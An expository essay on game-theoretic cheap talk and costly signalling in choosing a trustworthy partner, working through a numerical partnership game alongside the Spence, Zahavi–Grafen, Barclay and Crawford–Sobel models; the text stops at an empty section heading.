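# Cheap Talk and Costly Signals in Choosing a Partner: When Free Messages Reveal Who Can Be Trusted

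## Choosing a partner whose trustworthiness cannot be seen

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the listener. A costly signal is an act that uses up something the sender values, such as money or time, and can therefore show an observer what kind of person the sender is. Formal models of costly signals date back to the 1970s and models of cheap talk to the early 1980s. Economists, biologists and sociologists have used them to study how people learn from someone who has a motive to mislead them. Choosing a partner is one of the harder cases, because trustworthiness cannot be seen and untrustworthy people have at least as much reason as anyone to claim it.

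A homeowner wants an extension and has found a builder she does not know. She can pay him in small instalments after each stage of work. This is safe for her, but he cannot order materials in bulk or keep a crew on the job, so both of them gain only a little. She can instead pay most of the price in advance. An honest builder would then work faster and more cheaply, and both would do well, but a dishonest one would keep the money without doing the work. The builder says she can trust him, but he would say so whether or not he was honest, so she has to decide how much weight, if any, to give his assurance. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) lists similar situations: buying a used car, hiring someone who may leave once trained, and bribing someone who may keep the money and do nothing in return.

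### The basic terms

The homeowner is the *chooser* and the builder is the *candidate*. The candidate's *type* is the characteristic that he knows and she does not, which here is whether he is trustworthy. People can be trustworthy for different reasons. Przepiorka and Diekmann mention a sense of fairness, guilt, a lack of opportunity to cheat, concern for reputation, and the prospect of more business with the same person. The chooser does not need to know which reason applies as long as the conduct is the same, but the reason may greatly affect what evidence could convince her.

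A *message* is anything the candidate says or does in the chooser's sight before she decides. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' payoffs do not depend directly on the message. The words "you can trust me" affect the builder's payoff only through what the homeowner does after hearing them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe such messages as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable", but they object to the inference that nobody has an incentive to tell the truth when talk is cheap. A speaker has a reason to be accurate if a misinformed listener would make a mistake that also hurts the speaker.

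A *costly signal* has a direct cost to the sender, but it is informative only if that cost, or the gain from sending it, differs between types of sender. A used-car dealer with sound cars can give a three-year guarantee and expect few claims, while a dealer who knows that his cars are lemons cannot afford one. If the guarantee cost both dealers the same and brought them the same gain, a buyer would learn nothing from it.

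An *equilibrium* is a stable pattern of play in which each type of candidate sends the message that serves him best, given how the chooser responds. The chooser picks the response that serves her best, given what she believes after each message, and her beliefs match who actually sends it. For example, if the two types are equally common and trustworthy candidates send a certain message twice as often as untrustworthy ones, she believes that a candidate who sends it is twice as likely to be trustworthy as untrustworthy.

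In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different messages, so the message reveals the type. In a *babbling equilibrium*, messages are unrelated to type and the chooser ignores them. In intermediate cases, a message shifts the chooser's belief without making the type certain. A *mimic* is an untrustworthy candidate who sends the message that trustworthy candidates send.

### Ability, fit and trustworthiness

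The builder might tell the homeowner that he is skilled, that he likes her sort of job, or that he will not run off with the money. The first claim is about his ability, the second about his fit with her, and the third about his trustworthiness, meaning what he will do when he could gain by cheating. A speaker has different reasons to be honest about each.

Nearly everyone wants to seem able, so a bare claim of ability is suspect. Ability does, however, often admit of a test. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who, if there is a piano in the room, can prove that she is at least as good as she sounds. (She cannot prove that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose.)

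Claims about fit can be honest even when they are not tested. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm, Rayco, that has two jobs to fill and cannot see the ability of its applicant, Sally. The demanding job needs high ability. The undemanding one is better done by someone of low ability, because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally also prefers the job that suits her ability. She gets 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from a mismatch. She therefore tells Rayco the truth, since a lie would get her the wrong job. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-signalling*, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

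The homeowner cannot test a builder's trustworthiness beforehand, because a dishonest builder can behave well until the money arrives. Misplaced trust also benefits the person who receives it, whereas a bad fit is unpleasant for both sides.

People seem to judge competence and integrity separately when they choose a partner. Hampshire, Hamill and colleagues (2017), in *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, studied eight herbal clinics in Ghana and ten in Tanzania, where regulation is weak, and interviewed 68 patients about how they had picked a healer. The patients wanted both qualities and looked for different signs of each. A white coat, certificates on the wall and labelled bottles suggested competence, while a caring manner, modest charges and prayer with the patient suggested integrity. Several of these signs are easy to copy, so Hampshire and colleagues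 separate the problem of finding visible signs of trustworthiness from the harder problem of knowing whether those signs can be trusted. A smile does not help with the harder problem because honest and dishonest healers can smile equally well.

Research on partner choice usually takes a partner's value to depend on both the ability and the willingness to confer benefits (*Children's Trait Inference and Partner Choice in a Cooperative Game*). Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, studied how people weigh the two. They gave 298 people either $2.50 or $0.50, and each gave a stranger either half or a fifth of it. Another 489 people saw how two of these givers had behaved and picked one as a partner for a second round. Some had to choose between a rich but stingy giver and a poor but fair one. When the givers' wealth had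 only a 10% chance of changing, 49 of the 86 choosers who stated a preference took the fair giver, although the stingy one could be expected to give them 46 cents and the fair one only 35. That majority is too small to rule out chance. When rich and poor had even odds of swapping places, 73 of 85 took the fair giver, but in that case the fair giver also had the higher expected payout. More clearly, the study shows that some choosers will give up a little money for a partner who shares. However, they had all seen how their candidates behaved in an earlier round, while the homeowner has only the builder's word.

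### The partnership game

A numerical version of the homeowner's problem shows exactly when that word is worth something. The chooser can offer a candidate either a limited deal, which corresponds to payment by instalments, or an unsecured partnership, which corresponds to payment in advance. Half the candidates are trustworthy. Everyone knows this proportion and the payoffs below, but only the candidate knows his own type.

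| The chooser's offer | Candidate is trustworthy | Candidate is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited deal | chooser 1, candidate 1 | chooser 1, candidate 1 |
| Unsecured partnership | chooser 3, candidate 3 | chooser −3, candidate 5 |

Suppose the chooser hears nothing. A partnership brings her 3 half the time and −3 the other half, which is 0 on average. The limited deal brings 1 for certain, so she offers it.

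If the chooser believes that the candidate is trustworthy with probability *p*, a partnership is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 to her. Withholding trust is worth 1, so *p* must be at least 2/3 for a partnership to be worth as much. Przepiorka and Diekmann derive a similar threshold for a game in which trustworthy people are those who expect to deal with the chooser again. Below the threshold, the chooser withholds trust even from candidates who would have honoured it.

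A chooser who could see types would offer partnerships to trustworthy candidates and limited deals to the rest. The chooser would then average 2 instead of 1, and trustworthy candidates would get 3 instead of 1. Untrustworthy candidates get the limited deal either way, so they gain nothing from being hard to identify, even though it leaves everyone else worse off.

### Why free messages reveal nothing here

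Suppose the candidate can now speak before the chooser decides. Ideally, trustworthy candidates would say "you can trust me", untrustworthy ones would say something else, and the chooser would offer a partnership to anyone who made the claim.

This pattern cannot last, because an untrustworthy candidate gets 1 by keeping quiet and would get 5 by making the claim. The chooser could tolerate some mimicry. If all of the trustworthy and a fraction *x* of the untrustworthy make the claim, her belief that a candidate who makes it is trustworthy is 1/(1 + *x*), which is at least 2/3 as long as *x* is no more than one half. But no untrustworthy candidate has a reason to stay quiet just to keep *x* low. Once they all make the claim, her belief returns to one half and she goes back to the limited deal.

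A general argument shows that no subtler code can do better, even with more messages or with candidates who vary what they say. The argument uses *q*, the probability that the chooser offers a partnership after a given message.

1. A trustworthy candidate who sends the message expects 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. An untrustworthy one expects 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Both figures rise with *q*, so both types want the message with the highest *q*.
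2. It follows that every message in use has the same *q*. If one message won more partnerships than another, both types would send it and nobody would send the other.
3. Half of the candidates are trustworthy, so the chooser's beliefs after the various messages, weighted by how often each occurs, must average one half. At least one message in use therefore leaves her with a belief of one half or less. This falls short of 2/3, and she answers that message with the limited deal, which means that its *q* is 0.
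4. Since every message in use has the same *q*, it is 0 for all of them. The chooser offers the limited deal whatever she hears, and everyone gets 1.

Talk can still carry some information even though it does not change the chooser's response. Suppose that trustworthy candidates say "you can trust me" six times in ten and untrustworthy ones four times in ten. The chooser then believes a candidate is trustworthy with probability 0.6 if he says it and 0.4 if he does not. Both figures are below 2/3, so she offers the limited deal either way, and candidates have no reason to prefer saying it or not saying it. Sobel states the general result with a condition that excludes ties of this kind.

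The result also does not depend on there being so many cheats. If four candidates in five were trustworthy, the chooser would offer everyone a partnership and expect a payoff of 1.8 from it. Messages would still not affect her choice, though she would need them much less.

The proof depends on the assumption that both types want the same response from the chooser. The trustworthy candidate and the mimic would act differently in a partnership and gain different amounts from it (2 and 4 respectively, compared with the limited deal), but both want it. Sobel draws the same conclusion for a labour market in which workers of every ability prefer a higher wage. If a free message could raise the wage, all of them would send it, so they all end up with the same pay.

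The example of Sally and Rayco shows why this feature matters. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the demanding job paid better, so that a low-ability Sally got 2 from it instead of 0, and all other payoffs stayed the same, Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Rayco could then learn nothing from her claim.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, find free talk equally uninformative in a model of two groups on the edge of violence. Normal groups prefer peace if they trust the other side enough, while bad groups always fight. A normal group benefits when its opponent holds back, whether or not it plans to fight, so an offer of peace proves little. They also find that an arbitrarily small cost of sending the message makes it somewhat informative, provided the cost makes sending it more worthwhile for the normal group than for the bad one.

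The argument also assumes that the chooser has only two possible responses, so a candidate cares only about the chance of a partnership. With more responses, messages can sometimes reveal a candidate's type. Suppose there are three responses, worth 1, 2 and 3 to a candidate of either type. If one message brings the response worth 2, and another brings a coin toss between the other two, a candidate who cares only about the average is indifferent between the messages and may let his type decide which to send. The chooser must also be indifferent between the two responses in the toss. Lipnowski and Ravid worked out in 2020 what senders can achieve when their preferences do not depend on their type. However, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some of these equilibria disappear once the sender's preferences depend even slightly on his type.

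The other condition is that candidates lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin assume this for the sake of the theory, but they note that real people seem to lie less than it implies.

### Babbling

The partnership game has the same outcome as it would if nobody had spoken. Any cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium can end this way, because it has a babbling equilibrium. In Sobel's construction, the chooser treats every message as uninformative, keeps her initial belief, and chooses the best response given that belief. Since the candidate's message doesn't affect her response, he loses nothing by choosing it without regard to his type. His message then carries no information about his type, so she is right to ignore it.

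This construction doesn't require a conflict of interest, so it proves little about the value of talk. It also works for Sally and Rayco in the original example, where both want her in the right job. Rayco gets 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and 0 from a mismatch. If Rayco ignores what she says and keeps its 50–50 belief about her ability, it gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 on average against 0.5 for the demanding one. An able Sally then gets the wrong job, even though she had no reason to lie about her ability.

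Farrell and Rabin call this outcome absurd. They argue that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Talk can fail because the listener has good reason to disbelieve the message, but she is unlikely to ignore what the words mean. This is a judgement about how people behave, not a theorem, because the definition of equilibrium alone allows babbling in every cheap-talk game.

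The useful test for a game is whether it has any other equilibrium with a different outcome. The game between Sally and Rayco has a separating equilibrium, in which she states her ability and gets the matching job. In Farrell and Rabin's example, she could equally say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if Rayco knew the code. The partnership game has no equilibrium with a different outcome, because the chooser always offers the limited deal in equilibrium, as the four-step argument shows.

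The partnership game has to change to produce a different result, and theorists disagree about what usually changes when real people manage to trust one another. According to Spence's theory of education and Zahavi's theory of animal ornaments, a claim becomes believable when it carries a cost that the wrong type would not accept. Others, following Crawford and Sobel's model of free communication, hold that candidates and choosers often share an interest in a good match, and that free messages can then be honest. A third explanation is that honest messages are free but false claims are penalized. It is doubtful whether any of these solutions survives mimicry, since the wrong type has a reason to copy any message that wins partnerships.

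## The view that a claim needs a cost to be believed

According to the theory of costly signalling, the chooser in the partnership game should judge candidates by what they are willing to give up rather than by what they say. Even though every candidate wants the same thing from her, she can rely on a sacrifice that only trustworthy candidates find worth making.

### Education

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can learn anything from job applicants. The employer finds out how productive people are only some time after hiring them. Applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for describing themselves accurately, so Spence set aside what they say and considered what they have spent money, time and effort to get. His main example is education.

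In Spence's numerical example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2, and it doesn't make either more productive. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *k* units of education belongs to Group II, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then get either exactly *k* units or none, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. Group I workers get none if 1 > 2 − *k*, or *k* > 1. Group II workers get *k* units if 2 − *k*/2 > 1, or *k* < 2. If *k* is between 1 and 2, only Group II workers get the education, so the employer's experience confirms the belief.

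If the requirement is 1.5, for example, meeting it would cost a Group I worker 1.5 and a Group II worker 0.75, for the same raise of 1. The result depends on this difference in cost, as it did with the used-car dealers' guarantee, but a difference may not be enough. Spence points out that if education came only in blocks of one unit or three, no requirement would work in this example, because one unit would not keep Group I out and three would cost Group II more than the raise.

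### Handicaps

Peacocks' tails posed a similar problem for biologists. Darwin thought such ornaments evolved because females preferred males who had them, but he could not explain the preference. R. A. Fisher suggested that the preference could sustain itself once it had started, because females who chose ornamented males would have attractive sons.

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that an ornament is useful to the female because it harms the male. A long, bright tail makes a peacock easier for predators to see and catch, so a male who has survived with one has passed a test that a weak male would probably fail. Zahavi saw this as protection against bluff. If an ornament were merely correlated with good genes, the correlation could break down and poor males could come to have it too, whereas a handicap tests each male who carries it. He accepted that the arrangement has disadvantages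 for both sexes. Males spend time and energy and take risks, and females may get less help from their mates and bear sons with the same handicap. A female would do better with an equally good male who had no such tail, if she could recognise him.

Zahavi offered his cases as illustrations and not as proof. As Hurd (2010) recounts in *Honest Signaling*, theorists such as John Maynard Smith were sceptical, and the idea gained wide support only after Alan Grafen showed with a mathematical model that it could work. In that model, which Grafen (1990) set out in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, each male has a fixed quality that females cannot see, and he chooses how much to advertise. Females judge his quality from his advertising. Grafen makes three main assumptions:

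- Advertising lowers a male's fitness if nothing else changes.
- A male's fitness rises when females think better of him.
- The cost of advertising a little more, divided by the benefit of seeming a little better, is smaller for males of higher quality.

Grafen proved that a stable pattern then exists in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Conversely, he proved that in any stable signalling system where better males advertise more and males benefit from seeming better, the signal must be honest and costly, and relatively costlier for worse males. Roughly, females would stop attending to a signal that was unrelated to quality. If extra advertising improved a male's standing and cost nothing, every male would do more of it. Since better males advertise more than worse ones, extra advertising must bring them more benefit relative to its cost.

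Grafen's third assumption is a version of what economists call *single crossing*. Sobel defines this, roughly, to mean that if a lower type is willing to send a higher signal to get a better response, any higher type strictly prefers to do so. The name comes from a diagram in which each type has a curve through the combinations of signal and response that the type finds equally good. The curves of any two types cross at most once.

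The condition depends on costs relative to gains, so a difference in either can satisfy it. In one of Sobel's examples, a safer driver accepts partial insurance for a lower price, while a riskier driver pays more for full cover. The safer driver loses less by forgoing full cover because he is less likely to need it.

### The price of a partnership

Suppose the chooser in the partnership game offers a partnership to anyone who sends a certain signal and a limited deal to everyone else. Before counting the signal's cost, a trustworthy candidate gains 2 by sending it (3 instead of 1), and an untrustworthy one gains 4 (5 instead of 1). A separating equilibrium, in which only trustworthy candidates send the signal, therefore requires that it cost them at most 2 and untrustworthy candidates at least 4.

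A builder might, for example, arrange for the homeowner to visit ten of his former customers. This is easy for a builder whose customers are satisfied. A builder with no satisfied customers would have to find ten people willing to pose as them, and he would not do it if that cost him 4 or more.

In the partnership game, the cheat gains twice as much as the trustworthy candidate, so a signal that separates them must cost the cheat at least twice as much. If it costs the trustworthy candidate 2 and the cheat 3, the costs differ in the direction that Spence requires, but the cheat still comes out ahead by 1. In Spence's labour market, both groups gain the same amount from the higher wage, so a difference in cost can separate them by itself.

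A signal that costs both types the same cannot work in a single encounter. To separate them completely, the cost would have to be at most 2, so that trustworthy candidates would send the signal, and at least 4, so that cheats would not. Partial separation fails too, because a cheat gains twice as much as a trustworthy candidate from the same increase in the chance of a partnership. If any trustworthy candidates sent the signal, every cheat would send it as well. The chooser would then put the probability that a sender is trustworthy at one half at most and offer the limited deal, so nobody would have a reason to send the signal.

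Trustworthiness is harder to signal than the qualities that Spence and Zahavi had in mind. Hurd reports an objection by the biologist Tom Getty that handicap models usually give every male the same benefit from a successful courtship, although better males may be able to raise more young from it. Such a difference would favour honest signals. When the hidden quality is trustworthiness, however, the less trustworthy partner gains more from being chosen, at least if the partners deal with each other only once.

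### Gifts and slow starts

Suppose the chooser and the candidate deal with each other repeatedly, and each period is worth 0.8 of the one before. A payoff of 1 in every period is then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. A trustworthy candidate earns 3 per period in a partnership, which is worth 15, or 10 more than the 5 he would get from limited deals. A cheat takes 5 in the first period, and the chooser then gives him only limited deals, worth another 4. His total is 9, which is 4 more than he would get from limited deals alone, the same gain as in a single encounter.

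An upfront cost of 5 now separates the two types, even though both would pay the same, because the trustworthy candidate spends 5 to gain 10, while the cheat would spend 5 to gain 4. Any equal cost between 4 and 10 would work. More generally, if each period is worth *d* times the one before, a trustworthy candidate gains 2/(1 − *d*) and a cheat still gains 4, so an equal cost can separate them if *d* is above one half.

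These figures assume that an untrustworthy candidate cheats at the first opportunity. A cheat who cared as much about the future as the honest candidate could earn 15 by behaving well, and the prospect of more business would keep him honest. The assumption makes more sense if the types differ in how long they expect to stay. A builder who is about to leave town gets 5 from a partnership instead of 1, so he also gains 4, and he has no future business to protect.

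Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, review several explanations of this kind. Only a suitor who intends to stay can recover the cost of an expensive courtship over the following years. A costly apology is worth making only for someone who will not go straight back to doing harm. Similarly, the demands of a religious ritual may be worth bearing only for people who mean to remain in the group and cooperate. In some of the courtship models they cite, the gifts are costly but useless to the recipient, and the signal depends only on what the suitor has given up.

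Slow starts can also separate the types, depending on the terms. If the homeowner simply begins with a few limited deals, she avoids the builder who is about to leave town, because he will have gone before she trusts him. A cheat who can wait is harder to deter, because he earns as much in the meantime as he would have without her trust and still gets his chance to cheat later.

To deter a cheat, the chooser must make the early periods worth less to him than his alternatives. Suppose that candidates can always find limited deals with someone else, and that the chooser insists on a trial during which the candidate earns 0 instead of 1 each period. With a three-period trial, the partnership is worth 15 × 0.8³, or about 7.7, to a trustworthy candidate, and 9 × 0.8³, or about 4.6, to a cheat. Either could get 5 by refusing the trial, so only the trustworthy candidate accepts. A two-period trial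 would not deter the cheat, and a five-period trial would deter the trustworthy candidate too.

### Help as a signal of concern

An honest candidate can have more at stake even if the two sides never meet again. In Barclay and colleagues' own model, people help others to show that they care what happens to them. A candidate may have a *stake* in the chooser's welfare because, for instance, they are related or he depends on her to help defend the group.

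A sender first decides whether to help a receiver, at a cost *c* to himself and a benefit *b* to her. She then decides whether to trust him, and he decides whether to repay or betray her trust. His stake, *V*, which only he knows, is the value he places on her welfare relative to his own. It runs from 1, when he values them equally, through 0, when he is indifferent to her, to −1, when he gains as much as she loses.

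With the payoffs of the partnership game, repaying her trust is worth 3 + 3*V* to him and betraying it is worth 5 − 3*V*, so he repays if *V* is greater than 1/3. In this version, a candidate is trustworthy if he cares about the chooser more than a third as much as he cares about himself.

Such a candidate gains 2 for himself from being trusted, plus 2*V* because the chooser also gains 2. He also values the help's benefit to her at *bV*, so he will help if its cost *c* is less than 2 + *V*(2 + *b*). A candidate who is indifferent to her gains 4 by winning her trust and betraying it, so he will not help if *c* is above 4. Suppose the help costs 4.5 and is worth 4 to the chooser. A candidate with a stake of one half will help, because his limit is 5, but an indifferent one will not. Without the prospect of being trusted, even the caring candidate would not help, because the help itself is worth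 only 2 to him.

Hostile candidates can be harder to deter than indifferent ones, because they count the chooser's losses as gains. In this example, the help she receives exactly offsets her loss from a betrayal, so hostile candidates have nothing extra to gain and a cost of 4.5 deters them too.

Barclay and colleagues also find that the help need not benefit the receiver at all. If *b* is 0, a trustworthy candidate still gains 2 + 2*V* from being trusted, so he may be willing to spend more on a useless gesture than a cheat would. This does not work with the payoffs of the partnership game, where 2 + 2*V* can never exceed the 4 that an indifferent cheat gains. It would work if betrayal were a little less tempting, for example if a cheat got 4 from a partnership instead of 5. He would then spend at most 3 on the gesture, while a candidate with a stake of three quarters would spend up to 3.5.

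The model implies that these signals should be most common between people with moderately strong ties. People who are very close trust each other without them, and people who mean little to each other do not find them worth the cost.

The case that Barclay and colleagues use to introduce the model comes from the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Martu women who hunt small animals divide the meat among everyone in the camp, and the best hunters give away the largest share of their catch. The women say that they gain friendship and trust by it, and generous sharers tend to hunt with other generous sharers. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, since the most generous women are also the best hunters and might attract good partners for that reason alone. (Barclay and colleagues also cite experimental work in which costlier or more genuine generosity won more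 trust.)

### Very small costs

The signals so far have all been costly, but Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also consider messages that cost almost nothing. In their model of two groups on the edge of violence, free messages reveal nothing, as in the partnership game, because every type of sender wants the same response.

They then attach a tiny cost to a conciliatory message. The cost is lowest for a normal group that remembers the other side as peaceful, higher for a normal group with an alarming memory, and at least that high for a bad group. In the equilibrium they propose, only normal groups with a reassuring memory send the message, and the other side sometimes responds by holding back. As the cost shrinks, the other side holds back proportionally less often. But their proof has a gap, because in most of the cases it covers, the sender fights after sending the message, and a receiver who expected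 that would not hold back.

The partnership game has a similar equilibrium that is easier to check. Suppose a message costs a trustworthy candidate 0.1 and a cheat 0.4, and the chooser offers a partnership to one in ten of those who send it and to nobody else.

1. A trustworthy candidate expects to gain 0.2 from sending the message, which is more than the 0.1 he pays, so all trustworthy candidates send it.
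2. A cheat expects to gain 0.4, which is exactly what he pays. He does not mind whether he sends it, and in this equilibrium half of the cheats do.
3. Two thirds of the people who send the message are therefore trustworthy. At that level a partnership and a limited deal are worth the same to the chooser, so she is content to offer one partnership in ten.

The costs can be arbitrarily small, provided the cheat's is more than twice the trustworthy candidate's. The message then raises the chooser's belief that the candidate is trustworthy from one half to two thirds, and a candidate who stays silent is certainly a cheat. But trustworthy candidates end up with only 1.1 on average instead of 1, and the chooser still gets 1. If the costs fall further, so does the chance of a partnership. The chooser will offer a partnership to everyone who sends the message only if sending it costs cheats the full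 4.

### What honest candidates pay

Costly signalling accounts well for things that otherwise look foolish, such as useless gifts, dangerous ornaments and qualifications that do not improve anyone's work. It also predicts when a signal will stop working. If a careful job application impresses employers because it takes effort, it should impress them less once applicants can have software write it with no effort.

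The theory is harder to test than it looks. In Grafen's model, the best males carry the largest handicaps and still have the highest fitness overall. He therefore warns that it is probably a mistake to look for poor survival or few offspring as evidence of a real handicap.

Trustworthy candidates bear the cost of signaling. In a separating equilibrium of the partnership game, they spend up to 2 on the signal, while cheats don't send it and spend nothing. If the signal costs 2, trustworthy candidates end up with 1, the same as without it, and the chooser gets all the benefit. In the lasting relationship, an upfront cost that is the same for both types must use up at least 4 of the 10 that a trustworthy candidate gains. Sobel shows that the same holds in the standard models, where every type but the lowest spends more on signals than it would if the listener could see types directly. Even in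 the separating equilibrium with the least spending, each of these types must spend enough to deter the type below it from copying.

Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups in Spence's example are equally common and nobody can signal, the employer pays every worker the average product, 1.5. If the employer pays the higher wage only to workers with enough education, Group I workers get 1. Group II workers get 2 but must spend more than 0.5 on education, so they are also left with less than 1.5. A Group II worker can't do better by skipping the education, because the employer would then pay only 1. Spence also describes an equilibrium in which everyone gets the education because the employer would assume that anyone without it belonged to Group I. The employer then learns nothing from workers' education, and the money spent on it is wasted.

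In the partnership game, signalling does most good when trust would otherwise be absent. If half of the candidates are trustworthy, nobody gets a partnership without a signal, so even a costly signal creates value by making partnerships possible. If four in five are trustworthy, the chooser would offer everyone a partnership anyway. Introducing a separating signal that costs trustworthy candidates 1 then raises the chooser's average payoff from 1.8 to 2.6, but lowers each trustworthy candidate's payoff from 3 to 2 and each cheat's from 5 to 1. The total payoff falls by the amount spent on signals, because a cheat gains from a partnership what the chooser loses.

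Competition among many types can increase advertising further. In one of Grafen's examples, each male must advertise enough to distinguish himself from slightly worse males, who must do the same with those below them. As the quality of the worst male approaches zero, the advertising of all the better males increases without limit. Males also advertise more when females are choosier.

A candidate can deter cheats without wasting the whole cost of his signal if he gives the chooser something she can use. But a useful gift, unlike a useless one, gives her a reason to encourage candidates she does not intend to choose. It may be possible to avoid even more of the cost, since Hurd notes that in some plausible models the threat of a cost prevents exaggeration even though honest signallers incur no cost.

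## The view that a shared interest in a good match makes free talk honest

Honest candidates would not need costly signals if dishonest ones did not want to be mistaken for them. People arranging a job, a tenancy or a marriage often want to avoid a bad match as much as the other side does, which gives them a reason to describe themselves accurately. Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information through ordinary talk of this sort, and much less through costly signals.

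### Two versions of a job interview

Farrell and Rabin's two versions of Sally's interview with Rayco differ only in what a low-ability Sally gets from the demanding job.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High (both versions) | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Low, version 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |
| Low, version 2 | Sally 2, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

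In version 1, both "my ability is high" and "my ability is low" are self-signalling. Rayco averages 2 if it believes her and 1.5 if it ignores her.

In version 2, the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor how well Sally does it, so talk reveals nothing and Sally gets the undemanding job whether or not she is able. An able Sally then gets 0 instead of 2. Her claim to be able is not credible only because a less able Sally would gain by making the same claim.

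### Monitoring in the partnership game

The homeowner's problem resembles version 2, because a dishonest builder wants payment in advance as much as an honest one does. Better monitoring could reverse this. Suppose an inspector visits the site, and a builder who took the money without doing the work must repay most of it and loses other customers. Cheating in a partnership then leaves him with 0.5 instead of 5.

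An untrustworthy candidate then prefers the limited deal, which is worth 1 to him, while a trustworthy one still prefers the partnership, which is worth 3. This makes "You can trust me" self-signalling. The chooser can offer a partnership to everyone who says it and a limited deal to everyone else. Her average payoff is then 2, the same as if she could see each candidate's type.

She still needs to hear from the candidate. If monitoring punishes the cheat without compensating her, a partnership with a cheat still costs her 3, so offering one to everybody would bring her 0 on average, as before. (A candidate who is free to refuse the partnership can tell her his type by refusing it.)

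Monitoring makes talk informative only if it lowers a cheat's expected payoff from a partnership below what he would get from a limited deal. If monitoring cut that payoff from 5 to 2, he would still prefer the partnership, and talk would still reveal nothing. If a cheat who is caught gets 0 and one who escapes keeps 5, the inspector must catch more than four in five cheats to make them prefer the limited deal.

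The example also assumes that the untrustworthy builder cannot do the work and earn 3. If he could, monitoring would make him behave well and the chooser would not need his word. Talk is useful when some candidates would do badly in a partnership even if they tried to honour it, perhaps because they have no crew or because creditors would seize the advance.

Monitoring by the chooser herself may not be credible. Once only trustworthy candidates claim to be trustworthy, she would never catch anyone cheating, so she would be tempted to stop monitoring. Cheats who expected this would start claiming to be trustworthy again. An inspector who visits every site regardless of what she wants avoids this problem.

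### Exaggeration within limits

In many cases the two sides agree roughly but not exactly. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a free message can convey in such cases. In the standard version of their model, the candidate's type *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser picks a response *a*, such as how much responsibility to give him. Her payoff is −(*a* − *t*)², so she wants *a* to equal *t*. His payoff is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants *a* to equal *t* + *b*. Both know his bias, *b*.

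Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant, Sally, who would like the employer, Rayco, to think she is somewhat more able than she is, because Rayco would then pay her more. But she does not want a job she cannot handle.

Exact claims are not credible even if the bias is small. Suppose the bias, *b*, is 0.1. If the chooser took claims at face value, a candidate whose type was 0.2 would claim 0.3. If she subtracted 0.1 from every claim, he would claim 0.4. He could raise his claim by whatever amount she subtracted.

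Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument only rules out precise claims. If the chooser distinguishes just a few broad categories, the smallest exaggeration available may be larger than the candidate wants. With a bias of 0.1, two categories work, with the boundary at 0.3:

1. Candidates who say "low" have types between 0 and 0.3, so the chooser responds with the average, 0.15. Those who say "high" have types between 0.3 and 1, and she responds with 0.65.
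2. A candidate at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4. "Low" brings him 0.25 less than that and "high" brings him 0.25 more, so he is indifferent between them.
3. Anyone below 0.3 wants a response closer to 0.15 than to 0.65 and says "low". Anyone above 0.3 says "high".

The candidate whose type is 0.2 would still like to be overrated by 0.1. But he truthfully says "low" because that gets him within 0.15 of the response he wants, while "high" would overshoot it by 0.35.

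Both sides benefit. The chooser's average loss falls from 0.083 without communication to 0.031 with it, and the candidate's falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

The same reasoning gives the largest possible number of categories. A candidate on any boundary must be indifferent between the categories on either side of it, which makes each category 4*b* longer than the one below. If there are *N* categories, their lengths can add up to 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. A bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, the candidate can convey nothing. Because the categories widen towards the top, the chooser learns less about strong candidates than about weak ones. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that equilibria of this form exist, but they confirmed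 the theorem and corrected the proof.)

Vagueness does not make free talk honest in the partnership game. In Crawford and Sobel's model, better candidates want better responses, and each candidate wants to be overrated only up to a point. A cheat in the partnership game, however, wants the chooser to trust him as fully as she would trust the most honest candidate.

In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) looked for a more general relationship between shared interests and honest talk. They generated random games with three equally likely situations, three messages and three responses, and measured common interest by how similarly the two sides ranked the responses in each situation. For each level of common interest, they sampled 1,500 games and checked whether each had an equilibrium in which free messages carried information that the listener used. The proportion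 of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. A few games had one even though the two sides ranked the responses in opposite orders in every situation. Some games of complete agreement had none, because the same response was best in every situation and the listener didn't need to know which situation they were in.

The overall level of agreement is therefore only a rough guide to whether talk helps in a particular game. In the partnership game, the chooser and the candidate agree whenever he is trustworthy, which is half the time, yet talk achieves nothing.

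### Comparing one's own strengths

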